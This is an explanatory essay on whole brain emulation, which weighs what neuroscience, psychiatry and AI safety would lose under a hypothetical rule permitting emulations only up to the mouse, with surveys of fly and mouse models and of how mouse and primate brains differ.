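# What would be lost if brain emulation stopped at the mouse

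## Brain emulation, the order of species, and what a halt at the mouse would forbid

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that does what a brain does by carrying out the same internal causal steps. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal, but researchers now have complete wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain and rough working models built on them. At least one company plans to move from the fly to the mouse and then to people.

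A working emulation of a human brain might be a being with its own interests and the capacity to suffer. One way to avoid creating such a being is a mouse cap, a rule that allows emulations up to the mouse but forbids running one of a monkey, an ape or a human. How much neuroscience, psychiatry and AI safety would lose depends on what counts as an emulation, how far emulation of each species has progressed, and exactly what the rule forbids.

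### Emulation and simulation

The difference between simulation and emulation matters a lot here, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the steps that produced them. An emulation also produces those outputs for the same underlying reasons, at a stated level of biophysical detail.

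Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there is none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have written the same pages.

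The phrase "at a stated level of detail" covers a wide range of models. A modeler can treat each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, leaks some charge and fires when it crosses a threshold (a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron), or can track the ion channels along every branch of the cell. Nobody knows which level is enough, or whether an emulation must also include hormones, glial cells and the slow chemical signals between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns. An emulation without plasticity can react, but it can't form a lasting memory. Zanichelli and colleagues also separate whether a model has the right kind of parts to qualify as an emulation from whether it is a good one, two questions that public argument tends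 to confuse.

Building a brain emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording activity in a living brain, mostly by making neurons glow when they fire or by inserting electrodes. The second is mapping the brain's structure. Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, slice it, image the slices and trace the neurons through them to produce a connectome, a static map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. The third is modeling, which turns the map into equations and adjusts their parameters until the model's neurons behave like the recorded ones.

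These capabilities have advanced unevenly. Microscopes can scan dead tissue for as long as necessary, so maps of ever larger brains look feasible. Activity in a living brain must be recorded as it happens, and no method has captured every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. In mice, the best recordings reach about a million neurons, or roughly one percent of the brain. Emulating a mammal therefore requires working out how most of its neurons behave from their shape, wiring and molecules alone. This structure-to-function problem remains unsolved. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn the rules in small animals, where scientists can measure both structure and function, and then apply them to bigger brains.

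Many useful brain models are not emulations. One example is the digital twin, which here means a model that researchers train to predict the recorded activity of a particular brain or brain area, usually without copying its wiring. It counts as a simulation, so a cap on emulation at the mouse would not restrict it.

### How far each species has got

The mouse and human neuron counts below come from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the figures for the three smallest animals come from Zanichelli and colleagues. They also state that a cubic millimeter is 0.2 percent of a mouse brain and 0.00007 percent of a human one, which gives the mouse and human volumes. The macaque row uses the cell counts and brain weights that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published in 2007.

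| Species | Neurons | Brain volume | Neurons compared with the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | under 0.002 mm³ (the volume of the whole body) | 1/230,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 1/700 |
| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 | about 0.04 mm³ | 1/500 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 mm³ | 1 |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | about 85,000 mm³ | 90 times |
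| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.4 million mm³ | 1,200 times |

The cap excludes monkeys and people because of a guess about what kind of mind they have, not because the engineering suddenly gets harder after the mouse. The step from fly to mouse, which the cap allows, multiplies the number of neurons by about 500, compared with about 90 from mouse to macaque and about 13 from macaque to human. Neuron count doesn't explain the placement of the line either, since an elephant has some 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person.

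The worm has had a connectome since 1986 and now has about ten, but it still has no full emulation, as critics of the field often point out. One reason is that the worm wriggles, so the best recordings capture about half its neurons. Another is that even in an animal this small, neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses, which the connectome doesn't show. As a result, when one team activated the worm's neurons one by one and watched the rest, the signals often went somewhere other than the connectome predicted. The most integrated model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), runs 136 of the roughly 300 neurons in a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl.

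The larval zebrafish is transparent, which makes its neural activity easier to observe than any other vertebrate's. One dataset covers more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, sampled about once a second for two hours. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that fish's connectome within about a year. Working out how structure produces function requires activity and wiring data from the same individual, and such pairs are very rare. Most existing fish models cover one circuit or behavior, such as holding position in a current. A machine-learning model trained on the 70,000-neuron recording predicts activity across nearly the whole brain, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it uses none of the fish's wiring.

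Mapping is further along in flies. Researchers published a complete map of a female fly's brain in 2024. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), a consortium has now published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, connected through an intact neck, with 166,700 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor.

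The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Working models of the mouse brain cover only regions of it, not all of it. The five species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed do not include the macaque. A mapped cubic millimeter of human temporal cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

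One model has been run at full human scale. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. Schons calls even this effort "basic". The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than the width of a cell, so it doesn't match any real person's, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. Whether a mouse cap would have outlawed the model depends on how the cap was worded. A ban on "human brain models" would have covered it, while a ban on human emulations would not.

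### The quarrel over Eon's fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco startup, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, grooms itself and eats, beside a flickering display of a fly brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent "behavior accuracy", but did not explain what that figure measures. The emulation combined a female fly's connectome, connection strengths set by counting synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

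Two days later Eon Systems explained how it worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). When something happens in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, the matching sensory neurons switch on. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from the brain to the body and turns their activity into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". The body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again. The body had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and they described the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did.

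Neuroscientists were not impressed. Their best objection is that the body already has routines for walking and grooming, so almost any signal that triggers the right one at the right moment will make it look like a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would make much the same video. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

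Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington took the objection further by building a deliberately absurd animal. In *The digital sphinx* they attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body, put trainable networks between the two, and used reinforcement learning until the fly walked well. The demonstration is memorable, but it may match Eon's fly less closely than it first appears. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also joined its parts with reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's own post describes hand-set links and ready-made walking controllers. The sphinx's peer reviewers objected that Brunton's group had not tried a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's, and that worms, which undulate, may have real rhythm-making circuits that would help any body walk.

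Even so, "upload" is the wrong word. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The underlying brain model is serious science, and Shiu and colleagues had shown in 2024 that wiring alone predicts a fair amount about how flies feed and groom. But the demonstration couldn't show whether the connectome was producing the virtual fly's behavior. After the male connectome set off a craze for virtual flies that played video games, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how they worked and also concluded that no fly had been uploaded. The male connectome does include the nerve cord, which could in time replace some of the borrowed walking routines.

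A mouse cap would allow fly emulations, so whether Eon's fly counts as a brain emulation doesn't matter under the cap. If a company did the same with a monkey, the same argument would decide whether it had broken the rule. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes testing whether the model's internal compass behaves like a real fly's, whether its states change as a fly's do, and whether it carries one individual's memories. These are good scientific tests, but they would be awkward to use in law because an inspector has to run the model to apply them. A rule about what the model is built from would be easier to enforce. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, and an inspector could check that, along with the source of the wiring, before anyone ran the model.

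### Why anyone would stop at the mouse

The case for a halt rests on what could happen to the emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this case with a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and moves on to a human, Emma, whom it assembles from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She doesn't work at first. Her engineers adjust her by trial and error for the computational equivalent of several million years, until her processing resembles dreaming or psychosis, and then for another million or so until she thinks coherently. They then test her for safety by placing her in virtual situations without telling her. Bradley and Saad argue that each wrong in the story is easy to commit and that an emulation, once built, takes few resources to copy, though they don't predict that a typical emulation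 would go through all of this. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

Others took similar positions earlier. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Sandberg, who is far friendlier to emulation, advised in 2014 that researchers assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, including by developing some equivalent of pain relief.

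These arguments apply to mice as well as monkeys. Mice feel pain, so following Sandberg's advice means giving a mouse emulation the benefit of the doubt. Bradley and Saad extend moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests of its own, and a faithful mouse emulation would surely qualify. The first mouse emulations would probably also go through a long period of working only partly and badly, like Emma's, and a lab could copy a mouse emulation as easily as a human one. Andregg even takes seriously the possibility that Eon's fly has experiences and wants a rich environment for it, while Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

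A mouse cap limits the risk of suffering but doesn't remove it. It restricts the kind of mind anyone may create, but not the number. It protects much better against wrongs that require something like a person as the victim, since nobody can deceive a mouse about its past or break a promise to it. People who mainly fear that someone like Emma will be trapped and lied to get nearly everything they want from the cap. It does a good deal less for those who fear pain in general, and they might reasonably ask for a limit on the number of mouse emulations as well.

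Metzinger's limit and Bradley and Saad's both cover any mind that might matter morally, whatever its species, so either could rule out emulating a mouse. The mouse cap is best treated as a hypothetical compromise between people who want the science and people who fear what it might create.

### Versions of the cap

In its basic form, the cap forbids running a primate or human emulation but allows scanning. Researchers could map a whole macaque or human brain, synapse by synapse, and study the map for as long as they liked, since a stored scan doesn't suffer. But once a scan is finished, someone only has to decide to run it. Emma's makers had collected their scans for years before they first ran anything. A ban on scanning would be easier to enforce, because a human connectome at ten-nanometer resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes and is hard to make in secret, whereas large AI companies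 already have the hardware to run an emulation. By Schons's estimate, even the simplest human-scale simulation would need about 20,000 graphics processors, fewer than those companies own. But a scanning ban would also stop researchers from mapping the anatomy, which could teach them much about primate brains without emulation.

A cap must also specify whether it covers partial brain emulations, which are working copies of some of a brain's mechanisms that fall short of a whole mind. If it covers only whole brains, a lab may run a faithful copy of a macaque's visual cortex or a human hippocampus. Several of the medical and safety uses need only partial emulations, so a cap that included them would block far more useful research. A cap that exempted them would need an arbitrary line between a part and a whole brain. The 90 percent threshold is a convenient way to classify models, but there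 is no reason to think that a brain with 89 percent of its neurons can't suffer.

The proposals also differ in duration. Metzinger's moratorium has an end date, while Bradley and Saad's delay lasts until the ethical problems are resolved. Schons thinks a human emulation will likely come within the next few decades, but Bradley and Saad allow that it may take decades or never happen. A temporary cap loses almost nothing directly if it lapses before anyone could have built a human emulation, whereas a permanent one gives up everything that only such an emulation could provide. Below, "mouse cap" means the permanent ban on running whole emulations, with scans and parts allowed, unless otherwise specified.

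### Counting the loss

Much of what a human emulation might do would be achieved anyway, so counting all of it as lost would overstate the effect of the cap. For each use, the loss is what a primate or human emulation would supply, minus what a mouse emulation supplies and what scientists can get by other means, such as recordings from patients, donated tissue, static connectomes, digital twins or ordinary AI.

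Andregg gives three purposes for emulation: understanding the brain and treating disease, discovering the algorithms that evolution found, and uploading people. A cap at the mouse would forbid uploading entirely, because a person can live on in a computer only if a human brain is emulated. The loss to disease treatment is much harder to estimate. Mice are already used in a large share of that research, and doctors learn a great deal directly from patients, so the loss could be large or close to nothing.

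The subtraction can also go wrong in the other direction. A perfect mouse emulation would be as misleading about humans as a real mouse is. A drug that calms real mice but fails in patients should also calm the emulated mouse. A mouse emulation should therefore be credited only with what carries over to the species people care about.

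## What working mouse brain models have shown, and what a complete one would add

Nobody has emulated a mouse brain, so researchers can't say from experience what they would learn from doing it. But they have recorded the activity of a block of mouse cortex and then mapped its wiring, built a network that predicts how a mouse's visual neurons respond to video, and simulated the whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer. Although these are all far from an emulation, they give a fair idea of what a complete one would add and what obstacles remain.

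### A cubic millimeter, recorded and then mapped

MICrONS, a consortium of more than 150 researchers, made the cubic-millimeter map of mouse visual cortex, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*. The map is especially useful because its wiring and activity data come from the same animal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the consortium used a single mouse, engineered so that its excitatory neurons glow when active. In 14 sessions over about a week, the mouse ran on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports footage and moving patterns, while a microscope recorded a total of about 76,000 neurons. The team then removed that piece of brain, cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, imaged them for six months and used software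 to trace the cells from slice to slice.

On hand-checked samples, the software found 89 percent of the synapses, and 96 percent of those it marked were real. It followed dendrites, the branches that receive signals, very accurately, but it often lost the long, thin axons that send them, and people had to finish those by hand. In the published version, they had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, a little over 1 percent of the 120,000 or so in the block. Experts had also matched 15,439 of the mapped neurons to their recordings. For one fully traced cell that Bae and colleagues give as an example, 365 of its 1,412 output synapses lead to neurons matched to a recording. Learning how wiring shapes activity requires pairs of connected neurons that were both recorded, and these are much rarer than one would expect from the headline numbers.

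The data have already revealed one general rule: neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) found that this holds across cortical layers and visual areas, and that physical closeness doesn't fully explain it. This is a problem for older models, whose builders had to guess the wiring. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the Blue Brain Project built a model of 4.2 million rat cortex neurons by joining cells wherever their branches passed close enough, then pruning the connections until their density matched real tissue. A model wired this way can have the right number of synapses but put them in the wrong places.

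MICrONS is a dataset, not a model, and its gaps limit any model built from it. It recorded activity only from excitatory neurons, so nobody knows what the inhibitory cells in this block were doing. Electron microscope images show very little about which receptors and ion channels a cell carries. The dataset also leaves out most of the brain areas that send signals into the block. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, told Princeton University that the connectome "is not necessarily the neural code".

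### A digital twin that works on new mice

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings, pooled from about 66,000 visual neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. The network leaves out the brain's wiring. Most of it is a shared "core" that turns video into visual features. Smaller parts correct for where the mouse is looking and for how alert it is, judged by its running and pupil size. A final part gives each recorded neuron its own mixture of the core's features.

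To test whether the core had captured something common to mice, the researchers froze it and fitted only the smaller parts to four new animals. They scored the result by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new videos, scaled so that 1 is the best any model could do given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the median score across neurons passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of training data from each new mouse, while networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it was not trained on, including still images, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and moving noise. For the striped patches, its score passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of data, while the networks trained from scratch again needed over an hour.

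A correlation of 0.65 means the model captured only about two fifths of the variation that a perfect model could predict. It did much better on some specific properties. For the neurons most strongly tuned to the angle of a line or edge, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the real one.

The more surprising result is that the model's description of a neuron's function also helps predict its anatomy. Wang and colleagues applied the model to the MICrONS mouse and gave a simple classifier only the 512 numbers that describe each neuron's mixture of features. The classifier identified the neuron's visual area 68 percent of the time (25 percent by chance) and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to 32 percent of the time (9 percent by chance), though the model had received no anatomical data. So a neuron's structure and function are clearly linked in mouse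 cortex, which is encouraging. But this classifier predicts structure from activity, and emulating a whole mouse would require predicting activity from structure, with far fewer mistakes.

Wang and colleagues say that the model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice passively watching a screen. It doesn't learn from its visual input, and it has no body. Its neurons also don't connect to one another. Each gets its activity from the core, so deleting a thousand of them would not affect the rest. The model can still predict visual responses, but it can't be used for most experiments on how one group of cells affects another.

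### The whole cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Each neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, rather than a single point as in the fly models, so the simulation can calculate the voltage along its branches. Arkhipov told GeekWire that one second of brain activity takes up to 32 seconds to compute, which is fast for a model this detailed.

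The simulated neurons and synapses are not copied from a real mouse. The team drew on two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections, according to University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The connection database shows which regions send fibers to which, but doesn't list individual synapses. Nobody has a connectome of the whole mouse cortex, so the 26 billion synapses are statistical approximations.

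The team demonstrated speed and scale. When they announced the simulation, neither institution reported how well its activity matched recordings from mice. Arkhipov acknowledged that the model has no plasticity, only a crude version of the senses, and no neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave. It also has no body and none of the 60 million neurons outside the cortex. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be unfinished or wrong.

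The Allen Institute suggests using the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages neural networks. Seizures look like the more realistic target, because they last seconds or minutes and depend heavily on how excitable neurons are and how those neurons are connected, which the model at least approximates. Alzheimer's develops over years, through changes to synapses and cells that the model doesn't include.

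Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Arkhipov thinks a simulation of a whole macaque brain would fit on Fugaku. Feng, Lyu and colleagues have since simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, with the wiring estimated from MRI scans (*CerebroSim*, 2026). Their program saves memory by regenerating synapses from a formula as needed instead of storing them. This works because the synapses don't have to match any particular person's. A real person's wiring would follow no such formula, so someone would have to map and store it.

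### Inferring function from structure

To turn a map into a working brain, a modeler has to know how each neuron responds to its inputs and how strong each synapse is. Researchers can hope to learn most of this by watching the neurons in a larval zebrafish, but not in a mouse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimeters. That covers much of the cortex, but the cortex has only about 8.6 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Electrodes reach deeper but record a few thousand neurons at most. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would record the whole brain at once, short of something as speculative as "neural dust". The regions too deep to image this way include the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control sleep, hunger and much of fear.

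For most of the mouse brain, then, modelers can't avoid the structure-to-function problem. Knowing a neuron's shape and connections probably won't be enough to solve it, because different combinations of ion channels and synaptic strengths can produce nearly the same activity. This makes it easy to build a model that fits the data for the wrong reasons. In 2020 a group at the Allen Institute modeled a column of mouse visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons and tuned it to match recorded firing. They compared how the model's neurons and real neurons responded to different angles and directions of movement, and independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. Three years later, other researchers found that the model didn't match the pattern of electric currents across the cortical layers. To fix this, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback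 from other areas.

Molecular data should narrow down the possibilities. Electron microscopes show few molecules, but researchers can label proteins in expansion microscopy. They also swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its fine structure. One group has made more than 20 proteins visible in the same piece of mouse brain, though nobody knows how many would be enough.

Modelers are also getting better at combining different kinds of data. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, modeled about 67,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex using connectome data, measurements of single synapses, the electrical properties of each cell type and large-scale recordings. A single graphics processor can train the model in about 10 hours. Their approach is much closer to emulation than that of Wang's digital twin. But visual cortex is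 one of the best-recorded parts of the mouse brain, and a modeler working on the hypothalamus would have far less data to train on.

The mouse is the decisive test because it is the smallest commonly studied animal in which modelers have to rely on inference for most of the brain, and researchers can still catch their mistakes. Modelers could use rules learned from smaller animals and the well-recorded parts of mouse cortex to predict how certain neurons deep in the brain should behave, then test the predictions with electrodes in a real mouse. One collaboration has already recorded from 267 brain areas with electrodes, using 115 mice. Researchers can also switch a chosen type of neuron on or off in a living mouse and see whether the model changes in the same way. In people, such recordings come only from patients in clinical settings and cover tiny volumes, so a mistaken rule could go unnoticed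 for a long time.

Whether researchers can infer function from structure in the mouse matters to the case for stopping emulation there. If they fail, even with so many opportunities to check their inferences, they are very unlikely to succeed in people. We would then lose almost nothing by banning human emulation, because nobody could do it anyway. If they succeed in the mouse, a ban would start to mean a real loss. The answer won't come soon. Sven Dorkenwald, who helped lead the mapping of the fly brain, thinks a complete mouse connectome is achievable in 10 to 15 years and adds that "a connectome alone is not enough", according to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026).

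### What a complete mouse emulation would supply

The rules for working out brain tissue's function from its structure would be valuable even if nobody ran the finished emulation. Anyone with a detailed enough map of brain tissue could try applying them, even to tissue from species that no one is allowed to emulate.

The emulation itself would help most with behaviors that neuroscientists can influence through particular cells but can't yet explain. They have used light to turn genetically selected neurons on and off in mice, and have found cells that influence sleep, parental care, aggression, thirst and feeding, and others involved in encoding places. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, stimulating the cells that held a fear memory reproduced the activity seen when a mouse recalls it naturally. These experiments show that certain cells matter, but they show much less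 about what happens between those cells and the behavior, because nobody can observe the rest of the brain at the same time.

In an emulation, every neuron would be visible. Researchers could find out which synapses changed when a mouse learned that a tone means a shock, and whether reversing just those changes erases the memory. They could follow the same synapses while the mouse slept. They could also work out how a mouse uses its sense of place to decide to turn left, how an alarming smell makes it freeze, and why one mouse retrieves a stray pup while another ignores it.

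None of this would work with a stripped-down model. A frozen emulation can't form the fear memory. Navigation requires a body that moves through a space. Sleep and parental care depend on hormones and neuromodulators, which current models mostly omit. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signaling molecules, and neuroscientists have sensors for only a handful. An emulation that copied every synapse but left out these molecules might get parental care badly wrong even if it got vision roughly right.

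The biggest practical gain would probably be the ability to repeat an experiment on the same brain. A real mouse can learn to fear a tone for the first time only once, so researchers have to compare it with other mice. Even genetically identical mice differ lastingly in how anxious, curious and sociable they are, which makes the comparison less precise. With an emulation, researchers could save its state before training, train it, then restore the saved state and repeat the training with one receptor blocked. If they kept everything else the same, including any random numbers in the program, any difference would be due to the blocked receptor. They could do this for thousands of receptors and cell types, at any moment in the training. The results would be precise but would describe only one mouse, so researchers would need emulations of several animals to separate its quirks from what is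 true of mice in general.

### What should hold for other mammals

The findings closest to chemistry should carry over best to other mammals. Mammalian neurons use much the same ion channels, transmitters and receptors, so a rule that predicts a synapse's strength from its size and receptors has a good chance of working in a monkey, perhaps with different constants. The basic ways synapses strengthen and weaken should carry over too.

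Survival circuits are the next most likely to carry over from mice to other mammals. Every mammal breathes, sleeps, gets thirsty, avoids danger and nurses its young, and the brainstem and hypothalamus controlled these functions long before rodents and primates diverged. A mouse emulation could plausibly reveal the general plan of these circuits, which also interest some AI safety researchers as a source of social drives. The details will differ between species. For example, mice rely heavily on smell to recognize their pups, so what triggers parental care in a mouse may not trigger it in a monkey.

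It is harder to predict whether findings about navigation and memory would hold in people. All mammals have a hippocampus, and damage to it impairs memory in both people and mice, so it may well store memories in a similar way in both. How an animal uses those memories depends more on the cortex, where primates and mice differ most. Findings about how cortical areas divide up their work, especially toward the front of the brain, are the least reliable outside the mouse. The method of rerunning an experiment on the same brain would also work for primates, but a cap at the mouse would prevent anyone from using it on a whole primate brain.

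This ranking rests on shared ancestry and general biology, not on results from the mouse models. Wang's core transferred from some mice to others, but they were all young adults from the same engineered lines. That result gives no reason to expect the core to predict a macaque's neurons equally well. Even a model that predicted every spike in every mouse could be wrong about monkeys, because its training data wouldn't show where mice and monkeys differ. Arkhipov's estimate that a macaque brain would fit on Fugaku concerns the computer's capacity, not whether parameters measured in mice would be right for a monkey. Researchers will have to test a rule learned in mice on macaque neurons to find out whether it holds there.

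## How primate and human brains differ from mouse brains

Humans and mice last shared an ancestor an estimated 65 to 100 million years ago, and humans and macaques 20 to 27 million years ago. The evidence on how well mice model humans comes mostly from tissue. Mice and humans have much the same kinds of brain cells, but in different proportions and with different receptors. Primates also have a large area of frontal cortex that mice probably lack.

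### Whether mice have a prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex lies at the front of the brain and helps with planning, attention and self-control. Most of the human cortex has six layers, and the small, crowded cells of the fourth look like grains under a microscope. Korbinian Brodmann, who numbered the areas of the cortex in the early 1900s, treated this granular layer as the mark of prefrontal cortex. Rodents have no prefrontal cortex by that definition, because their whole frontal cortex lacks the layer. In 1948 Rose and Woolsey proposed defining prefrontal cortex as the area that receives fibers from a particular part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Every mammal has such an area. Most researchers now accept that rodents have a prefrontal cortex of some kind, according to *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction of Fear*.

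For a mouse emulation, which mouse areas match which primate areas matters more than what the areas are called. *Primate homologs of mouse cortico-striatal circuits* reports growing agreement that three areas on the inner surface of the mouse's frontal lobe correspond to areas 24, 25 and 32 in macaques and people. These areas lack a granular layer in both mice and primates. The granular prefrontal cortex, which makes up most of the human frontal lobe, has no agreed counterpart in rodents. *The prefrontal cortex* lists much the same granular areas in rhesus macaques as in people. So a scientist who manipulates a mouse's "prefrontal cortex" and one who scans a patient's may be studying quite different regions.

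Those who think rodents have an equivalent of the primate granular frontal areas base their view on function. *The Development of the Mesoprefrontal Dopaminergic System in Health and Disease* cites evidence that the rodent areas perform some of the functions of the granular areas on the side of the primate frontal lobe. *Foraging with the frontal cortex* compares the rat to a corner grocery and the macaque to Airbus. Both need accounting, so you could learn about accounting from either, but the grocery may have no research department. The granular layer also doesn't perfectly separate primates from other animals. Tree shrews, which are closely related to primates but have frontal lobes that look like a rodent's, have a granular layer in an area that lacks one in mice.

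A mouse emulation would still include some frontal cortex that matters to psychiatry. Mice probably have a version of area 25, for example. *Understanding them to understand ourselves* (Lear, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers altered the activity of this area in marmosets, small South American monkeys, and the animals became more anxious and less responsive to rewards. Other marmoset studies found that separate prefrontal regions handle two kinds of mental flexibility: switching to a different picture when the rewarded one changes, and switching attention from color to shape. Lear and colleagues credit this work with helping to distinguish forms of inflexibility in different psychiatric disorders. They wrote partly on behalf of Understanding Animal Research, a British group that defends animal experiments, so they have a reason to stress the need for monkeys.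 However, it is not disputed that mouse frontal cortex lacks a granular layer.

### The same types of cell, with different receptors

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones, so the RNA in a cell's nucleus shows what type it is. Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019), in *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, read the RNA in 15,928 nuclei from a strip of cortex on the side of the human brain. Four of their eight donors had died, and the other four were having brain surgery. They sorted the nuclei into 75 types (45 of inhibitory neurons, 24 of excitatory neurons and 6 of non-neuronal cells) and looked for the same types in two areas of mouse cortex. Every major class had a counterpart in the mouse, but only seven of the individual types matched one to one.

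Gene activity also differs between the matching cells. Hodge and colleagues compared 14,553 genes and found that two thirds of them differed more than tenfold in activity between mice and humans in at least one type of cell. The gene families that differed most included receptors and ion channels, which govern how a neuron responds to signals, and serotonin receptors ranked second. In mice, the gene for one serotonin receptor, HTR3A, marks a whole class of inhibitory neurons, but it isn't active in the matching human neurons. An accurate mouse emulation would therefore have many serotonin receptors in the wrong cells for a person, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to test psychiatric drugs.

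The comparison has some flaws, since the human donors were mostly older than the mice in relative terms and the areas of cortex weren't equivalent. Hodge and colleagues reply that gene activity is fairly stable in adulthood and that areas of mouse cortex differ much less from one another than from human cortex. Hyman (2018), in *The daunting polygenicity of mental illness*, adds that the stretches of DNA that control gene activity have changed a great deal since the human and mouse lineages split, so large differences shouldn't be surprising.

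A monkey emulation would correct much of the serotonin problem. *mRNA expression profile of serotonin receptor subtypes and distribution of serotonergic terminations in marmoset brain* found that most of these receptors have similar expression patterns in marmoset and human cortex, and that HTR3A is absent from both. A couple of the receptors also have similar patterns in rodents.

Newer atlases also show that mice and primates share classes of cell, with additions in primates. *Single cell spatial transcriptome reveals cell type organization in the macaque cortex* sampled 143 regions and distinguished 264 cell types. Its comparison with mice and people found types that only primates have, mostly in layer 4, the layer that defines the granular prefrontal cortex. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) covers deep structures that help select movements and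 form habits. The main classes of neuron there are the same in mice, marmosets, macaques and people, but primates have more numerous and more specialized interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory cells with local connections.

### Wiring and dendrites

RNA doesn't reveal which cells connect to which, so Moritz Helmstaedter's team at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research traced connections in cortex from mice, one macaque and two people. The samples contained about 1.6 million synapses in total. The human tissue came from tumor operations in which surgeons had to remove unaffected cortex to reach the tumor. This avoided a common worry about tissue from epilepsy patients, whose wiring may have changed after years of medication.

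*Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022) reports that the pool of interneurons is about 2.5 times larger in macaques and people than in mice. The extra interneurons mainly inhibit other interneurons. The team estimates that the network of connections between interneurons, which barely exists in mice, is about ten times larger in people. The balance between excitation and inhibition on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, is about the same in all three species. The number of synapses each pyramidal neuron receives rises only from about 12,000 in mice to about 15,000 in people.

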